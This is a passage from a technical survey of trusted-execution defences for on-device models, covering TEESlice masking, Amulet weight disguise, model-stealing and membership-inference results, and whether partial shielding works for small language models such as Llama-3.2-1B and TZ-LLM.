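Suppose the activations are 3 and 5, and the backbone's weights are 2 and 4, so the correct output is 26. With $p = 101$ and a mask of 60 and 99, the GPU receives 63 and 3, and returns 138. Subtracting the mask's own output, 516, gives −378, which is 26 modulo 101. If a fresh random mask is used each time, the attacker can learn nothing about the activations from the numbers that reach the GPU.

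Zhang and colleagues write that $p$ only has to be larger than $2^8$, the range of the activations, but it also has to be larger than the range of the outputs. With $p = 11$, the example would give 4.

The attacker could also tamper with the GPU's results, but the TEE can detect this without repeating the whole multiplication. It multiplies the weight table $W$ by a random vector $s$ in advance, and later checks whether $g(h)^\top s$ equals $h^\top (Ws)$, which takes only two short sums.

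### What TEESlice achieves, and what it requires

Zhang and colleagues tested TEESlice against both goals, with a device that returns only labels. The membership attack scored exactly 50% in all twelve cases. As with whole-model shielding, that score doesn't rule out leakage through the labels. Leino and Fredrikson's naive attack would still work against an overfitted TEESlice network.

The better reason for confidence is that the provider builds the network without training the exposed weights on the private data, so those weights can't contain any trace of it. In the exposed part, the private records affect only which slices survive the trimming, and that should reveal very little.

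Surrogate models stolen from TEESlice were 29.1% accurate on average, compared with 24.3% when the whole model was shielded and 78.3% when only the last layer was. The 1.23 in the table is an average of uneven results. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the surrogate was 30.9% accurate against TEESlice and 14.6% against whole-model shielding, but on CIFAR-100 TEESlice did slightly better for all three networks. Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two defences with up to 30,000 queries.

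TEESlice ran 4.95% of the computation inside the TEE on average. Shielding only late layers required 16.51% to stop membership inference and 82.13% to stop model stealing. The saving was greatest for VGG16, where TEESlice needed 0.6% or less. For AlexNet, it needed up to 12.48%, only a little less than the 15.78% required to stop membership inference by shielding late layers alone.

The 4.95% doesn't include the work of preparing the masks. Each prediction uses up a mask, and for each mask somebody has to compute $g(r)$ for every convolution in the backbone. If the TEE does this while the device is idle, it performs nearly all the computation that TEESlice was meant to move to the GPU. The user may not notice, but the battery will drain faster. The provider could instead compute the results on a server and send them to the device. For a standard ResNet18 and a 224 by 224 pixel image, the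 results would take up about 9.5 MiB per prediction at 32 bits each.

The speed tests used a desktop computer with Intel SGX, a different TEE, and an NVIDIA GPU.

| Images per second | AlexNet | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing shielded | 495 | 289 | 103 |
| TEESlice, across four datasets | 41–86 | 47–65 | 42–73 |
| Whole model shielded | 6.6 | 7.7 | 1.6 |

TEESlice was on average 18 times as fast as whole-model shielding, but AlexNet still ran 6 to 12 times slower than with no protection. GPU computation took only 2.84% of the time, data transfer took 35.61%, and the TEE's own work took most of the rest.

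Transfers would slow predictions on TrustZone too. DarkneTZ calls the secure world once per prediction, but TEESlice has to exchange data for each of the 20 convolutions in a ResNet18. Xie and colleagues measured 2.0 milliseconds per call on the Raspberry Pi, so 20 calls would add about 40 milliseconds to each prediction, or 3 milliseconds with their faster calls. Copying the activations would take additional time.

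TEESlice also can't protect a network that a company has already trained. The company needs the training data and has to train again, which in these experiments took about as long as training an ordinary network. It also needs a public backbone that suits the task. Many exist for photographs of animals or faces, but a company that trained its own network from scratch on satellite images would have to give up the features that network had learned and start from public ones. The slices might then have to be much larger to reach the same accuracy, and might not fit in the secure world.

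### Disguising the weights that stay outside

*Amulet*, by Mao and colleagues, also runs most of the computation on the GPU, but it doesn't require a public backbone. To protect the weights, it stores the entire network in normal memory in disguised form.

A layer without its bias multiplies its input $X$ by a weight table $W$. The TEE picks secret random tables $P$, $Q_0$ and $Q_1$, and gives the normal world these disguised versions:

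$$\tilde{X} = P X Q_0, \qquad \tilde{W} = Q_0^{-1} W Q_1$$

When the GPU multiplies them, $Q_0$ and its inverse cancel:

$$\tilde{X}\tilde{W} = P\,(XW)\,Q_1$$

The result is the correct output in a new disguise, and the next layer's weights are transformed to match it. For an example with single numbers, suppose the input is 3, the weight is 2, $P$ is 1, $Q_0$ is 5 and $Q_1$ is 7. The GPU multiplies the disguised input, 15, by the disguised weight, 2.8, and gets 42, which is the true output, 6, multiplied by $Q_1$.

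ReLU layers need a different disguise, because mixing activations would change which ones are negative. Before each ReLU, Amulet switches to shuffling the activations and multiplying them by positive random numbers. A positive multiplier doesn't affect which activations the ReLU sets to zero, so the GPU can apply the ReLU directly to the disguised activations. The TEE only has to disguise the input at the start and recover the label at the end.

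Mao and colleagues report that Amulet takes 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected network but is 8 to 9 times faster than running the whole network in the TEE. DarkneTZ adds far less delay when it shields only the last layer of a small network, but it leaves the other layers readable.

If the disguise holds, a thief who has Amulet's exposed weights can learn no more than one who can only send queries. Mao and colleagues prove mathematically that an attacker can learn nothing about the original weights from the disguised model. Their proof does not establish what an attacker can learn about membership from the activations. Shuffling the activations and multiplying them by positive numbers leaves their signs unchanged, so an attacker can still see what share of them is positive before each ReLU. DarkneTZ exposes much more, but this share still gives the attacker some information about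 how the network responds to a particular record.

Earlier attempts to disguise the exposed weights have failed. ShadowNet, the design in the table above that keeps the ReLU layers in the TEE, rearranged and transformed the weights outside it. Zhang and colleagues recovered 95% of those weights by comparing the disguised versions with the weights of a public model, and their attacks then worked about as well as on an unprotected network.

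## Does the reasoning carry over to language models?

The argument for shielding an image classifier's last layers is that they fit in the secure world, they reveal the most about the training data, and hiding them is supposed to protect the model. A language model's last layers do not fit in a phone's secure world. Whether they reveal the most about the training data is largely untested, and the closest experiment contradicts the claim that hiding them protects the model. None of the studies described here put a language model's output layer in TrustZone and then attacked the rest, so this section relies partly on arithmetic and on experiments that split the model differently.

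A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix $E$ has one row per token and converts each token into a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's width. A stack of decoder layers transforms these lists. The output matrix $W$ then turns the last list, $a$, into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W a$$

After the softmax, the software picks the next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A language model is therefore a classifier with one class per vocabulary entry, and it makes a new prediction for every token of its answer.

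### The output layer outgrows the secure world

Huang, Zheng and colleagues give Google's Gemma 4 E2B and E4B as examples of the capable models that now run on phones. Meta's slightly older Llama-3.2-1B is smaller and has simple dimensions to work with. Its vocabulary has 128,256 tokens and its width is 2,048, so the output matrix contains

$$128{,}256 \times 2{,}048 = 262{,}668{,}288$$

weights. At 16 bits each they take up 525 MB, or 501 MiB, which is 31 times the secure memory of the HiKey board on which Mo and colleagues tested DarkneTZ. Compressing them to 4 bits still leaves 125 MiB.

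The next table repeats the calculation for three other models. The widths come from *Your Model Is Leaking* (2026), a study of activations inside language models, and the vocabulary sizes from the models' published configurations.

| Model | Vocabulary | Width | Weights in output matrix | Share of all weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest version) | 50,257 | 768 | 39 million | 31% | 74 MiB | 18 MiB |
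| Gemma-3-1B | 262,144 | 1,152 | 302 million | 30% | 576 MiB | 144 MiB |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 128,256 | 2,048 | 263 million | 21% | 501 MiB | 125 MiB |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 4,096 | 131 million | 2% | 250 MiB | 63 MiB |

Even GPT-2, from 2019, would not fit at 4 bits. The share is largest in small models, which are the ones phones can run.

The output layer also becomes a substantial part of the computation. Llama-3.2-1B uses every weight in its output matrix once per generated token, accounting for about a fifth of its multiplications.

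Yang and colleagues got around the memory limit for image classifiers by passing encrypted weights through the secure world in pieces. With a language model, the whole matrix would have to pass through for every token. On the development board that Wang and colleagues used, decrypting 8 GB takes 0.9 seconds, so decrypting the 525 MB matrix would take about 0.06 seconds. For a 300-token answer, decryption alone would take about 18 seconds.

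### One matrix at both ends

Many small language models save memory by using the same matrix for input and output, so that $W = E$. These are called tied embeddings. GPT-2, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B all have them, while Mistral-7B has two separate matrices. With tied embeddings, the score for token $i$ is

$$z_i = E_i \cdot a$$

where $E_i$ is the row that represents the same token at the input. If the input layer runs in the normal world, as in DarkneTZ, an attacker can read the supposedly hidden output matrix there.

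Moving the input lookup into the secure world would not be enough. The first decoder layer needs the row for each token in the prompt, so if that layer runs in the normal world, the secure world has to send it those rows. An attacker could collect the entire matrix of Llama-3.2-1B this way with 63 prompts of 2,048 tokens each, without any confidence scores. A query limit wouldn't help, since 63 long prompts could be an afternoon's normal use.

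To keep the matrix secret, the provider would also have to shield the first decoder layer, so that the normal world receives only that layer's output. In Llama-3.2-1B this adds about 61 million weights. The provider would then be hiding both ends of the network, which together hold 26% of the weights.

One published design shields only the embedding layer, but for a different purpose. *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (2025) puts that layer in an Intel TEE on the user's machine and runs the other layers on remote servers. The design is mainly meant to protect the user's text from those servers, and it also replaces sensitive tokens with similar ones.

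The output matrix may also contain little worth hiding. Companies often adapt a public model with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and usually leaves the output matrix unchanged. In that case, anyone can download the same matrix with the public model.

### How much leaks about the training text?

Membership inference is much worse at identifying the text used for a language model's initial training than at identifying the training images of the overfitted classifiers in the DarkneTZ experiments. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on a public collection called the Pile. All five use the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of a text. No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code. The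 best result on the Pile as a whole was 0.558.

Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. First, the models were trained on an enormous amount of text, and on most of it only about once, so they had little opportunity to memorise any particular document. Second, members and non-members overlap. In the average Wikipedia article outside the training set, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences (strictly, sequences of seven text units) also appeared in the training set. They also warn that some earlier studies with high scores took their non-members from a later period than their members, and an attack can succeed on such a test by recognising newer text.

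Computer code is a partial exception. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.85 for a new attack on a Pythia model, tested on code from GitHub. A "blind" baseline, which uses only the text and not the model, reached 0.79 on the same test, so most of the attack's score may reflect differences between the member and non-member files. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the baseline found no members and the new attack found more than half, which suggests the model had memorised some code.

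The weak results on ordinary text could have been due to weak attacks. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by applying LiRA, the attack that compares a model with many reference models. They trained over 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. For models trained on each text once, with 20 tokens of text per parameter, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. The largest model, about the size of Llama-3.2-1B, scored 0.553.

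So there is a signal, but each attack needed 128 reference models to find it, and few attackers could afford to train that many at commercial scale. Models for phones are also usually trained on much more text per parameter than the models tested here. Duan and colleagues found that attacks generally weakened as training went on and the model saw more text, so the risk for real models may be even lower.

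A provider worried about this text would gain little from shielding the last layer, because an attacker learns little even when they can see the whole model. But a low membership score does not guarantee privacy. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily an attack identified a text as a member and how easily they could get the model to reproduce it. Duan and colleagues found that changing a few words in a training text was enough to make attacks classify it as a non-member, although the altered text could contain the same private facts.

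Fine-tuning is a more serious concern. A company might train a public model further on a few thousand customer emails, going over them several times. Duan and colleagues note that earlier successful attacks targeted models trained for more than ten passes, including fine-tuned ones, and in their own tests, attacks improved steadily with the number of passes. Hayes and colleagues saw the effect after one repetition. The attack on a model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 when the model trained once on all the text, and 0.744 when it trained twice on half of that text.

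Duan, Hayes and their colleagues used output probabilities in their attacks, so their results don't show which layers hold the membership signal. *On Active Privacy Auditing*, the audit of fine-tuned language models discussed earlier, compared layers. Its results support the layer ranking behind DarkneTZ but don't establish that the exposed layers are safe.

Shielding the final layers may not protect a language model against membership inference. If a company fine-tuned a public model with LoRA, an attacker could attach the public model's output matrix to the exposed, fine-tuned decoder layers and compute the probability of every token in a suspected training text. This would reproduce the output that the shielding was supposed to hide. None of these studies tried this attack.

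### Hiding early layers instead of late ones

An attacker can recover a language model's output matrix even without access to the rest of the model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues), cited in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), did this using the scores that a model returned through its interface. The attack works because $z = Wa$. Each answer contains one score per token, perhaps 100,000 numbers, but these are all computed from the $d$ numbers in $a$. After collecting more than $d$ answers, an attacker can use linear algebra to find $d$, and to find $W$ up to an unknown $d \times d$ matrix that mixes its columns.

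That uncertainty remains because someone using a remote service can't see $a$, but someone who controls a phone's normal world can see it and could solve for the matrix directly, as in the earlier example with 513 queries. For Llama-3.2-1B, this would take 2,048 queries if the device returned every score. It would be much slower if the device returned only the chosen token.

Huang, Li and colleagues looked for a better place to put the shielded layers. In their scenario, a vendor installs a secret model on a customer's hardware, lets the customer fine-tune most of it, and hides a few layers in a secure device. The attacker knows the architecture and copies all the exposed weights. The attacker then replaces the hidden layers with randomly initialized layers of the same shape and trains the combined model on the original's answers to 51,000 prompts.

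They tested the copies on 16 benchmarks, including reading comprehension, general knowledge, programming and mathematics. The table shows the average share of the original's score that the copy kept. In the paper, "DarkneTZ" refers to a split that hides the last decoder layer and leaves the output matrix readable.

| Model | Early layers hidden | Last decoder layer hidden | Whole model hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
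| Llama2-70B | 21.9% | 77.9% | 22.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 25.3% | 86.5% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5% | 73.7% | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 23.9% | 88.9% | 22.4% |

A score around 22% means that the copy is useless. It gets some multiple-choice questions right by guessing and almost nothing else.

The number of hidden layers doesn't explain the gap, although the early-layer version hid two layers of Llama2-70B and Phi-2 and the DarkneTZ version hid only one. When Huang, Li and colleagues hid the last two layers of Llama2-70B, the copy kept 74.9%. They also hid one layer of Llama2-7B at a time. On a slightly different average, the copy kept 31% with the first layer hidden, 37% with one halfway through, 69% with one three quarters of the way through and 86% with one near the end. Using more prompts barely improved the copy when an early layer was hidden. With 500,000 prompts, the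 copy of Llama2-7B went from 25.3% to 25.8% with an early layer hidden, and from 86.5% to 96.9% with the last layer hidden.

A plausible explanation is that errors in an early layer disturb every layer after it, while errors in the last layer affect only the output. Huang, Li and colleagues offer a theorem to this effect. In a simplified, infinitely deep model, replacing a layer before some critical depth makes the output collapse, so that every token has the same list of numbers apart from a scale factor. But the theorem covers replacements drawn at random from any continuous distribution, including one concentrated very close to the original weights. In a real model with 32 layers, a replacement that close would work almost perfectly, so the theorem can't explain why the copies failed.

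If the experimental result holds, shielding a language model's late layers is better for hiding membership, while shielding its early layers is better for hiding the weights. But the result conflicts with what Zhang and colleagues found for image classifiers, where protecting the weights took more shielding when it started from the input end than when it started from the output end.

The results may conflict because the attacks started from different weights. Zhang and colleagues' attacker replaced the shielded layers with layers from a public model, and early layers transfer well between tasks. Huang, Li and colleagues' attacker started with random weights, which is realistic if the vendor trained the whole model privately. If the secret model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the attacker can use the public model's first layers, which are probably close to the hidden ones, so shielding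 the early layers could be the weaker choice.

The attack may also have failed because it trained the replacement poorly. In one version, the attacker could read the hidden layers' output and trained the replacement to match it. For Llama2-7B, this meant imitating a single decoder layer with about 200 million weights. If the prompts averaged 100 tokens, 51,000 of them would yield around 21 billion output values, or roughly 100 for every weight. The attacker had plenty of information, yet the copy did no better than one built without any of the original's weights. A more careful attempt to fit that layer might succeed.

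Model size also matters for phones. In Phi-2 and Phi-1.5, which have 2.7 and 1.3 billion parameters, only hiding the first pair of layers gave strong protection. In OPT-350M, the smallest model tested, hiding the middle layers worked best. Shielding early layers also takes considerable memory by TrustZone standards. Mistral-7B needed about 100 million hidden weights, or 48 MiB at 4 bits.

Hiding early layers did not protect against membership inference. Huang, Li and colleagues ran an attack designed for fine-tuned language models against Llama2-7B, using news articles as the records. The AUC was 0.723 with an early layer hidden and 0.722 with 26 of the 32 decoder layers hidden and noise added to the output scores. They did not run this attack with only the last layer hidden.

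### Disguise the weights, or shield them all

Because so much of a language model would have to go in the secure world, researchers have tried leaving disguised weights outside, as *Amulet* does for image classifiers. Several of these disguises have failed. *Game of Arrows* describes an attack that compares the directions of the disguised weight vectors with those of known weight vectors. The disguises it examines largely preserve direction, so the attacker can match the vectors and undo the disguise. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) presents a newer attack that also recovers protected parameters.

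*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) shows that a time-saving shortcut introduces a weakness. Designs that mask activations with random noise, as TEESlice does, must calculate the noise's effect on every result. To avoid this slow step, some designs prepare a small set of noise vectors and their effects in advance, then mix them in new proportions each time.

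However, every mixture of $K$ vectors lies in the same $K$-dimensional space, so an attacker who watches enough traffic can identify that space and separate the noise from the data. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of Llama-3 8B in about six minutes. TEESlice avoids this problem only if it uses fresh noise for every prediction.

Wang and colleagues' system, TZ-LLM, runs every layer in TrustZone instead of splitting the model. They describe it as the first attempt to protect on-device language models this way. TZ-LLM also keeps the activations and the KV cache in secure memory. The KV cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them.

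The difficulty is loading the model. Llama-3-8B takes up 8 GB at 8 bits per weight, too much to reserve permanently on phones that have at most 24 GB. In a straightforward version, clearing the memory, reading the encrypted weights from storage, decrypting them and starting the software delayed the first token by 11.6 seconds. Because a language model always uses its layers in the same order, TZ-LLM loads and decrypts later layers while it computes earlier ones. After an answer, it keeps the first layers in secure memory for as long as the phone can spare the space.

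Compared with running the same models unprotected, TZ-LLM increased the average wait for the first token by 5.2% to 28.3%, depending on the model and task, and slowed the generation of later tokens by 1.3% to 4.9%. The unprotected version used the same loading method, so an app that always keeps its model in memory would start faster than either.

The NPU mainly helps with reading the prompt. On this board it made that 12.5 times as fast, but generating the answer only 1.3 times as fast. An app with short prompts could therefore run the whole model on the main processor in the secure world without slowing generation much, provided the secure world had enough memory and could use several cores.

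TZ-LLM protects the stored weights against an attacker who controls the normal world. Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels. They also do not address what someone can learn from the generated text, so membership inference and copying the model through queries remain possible.
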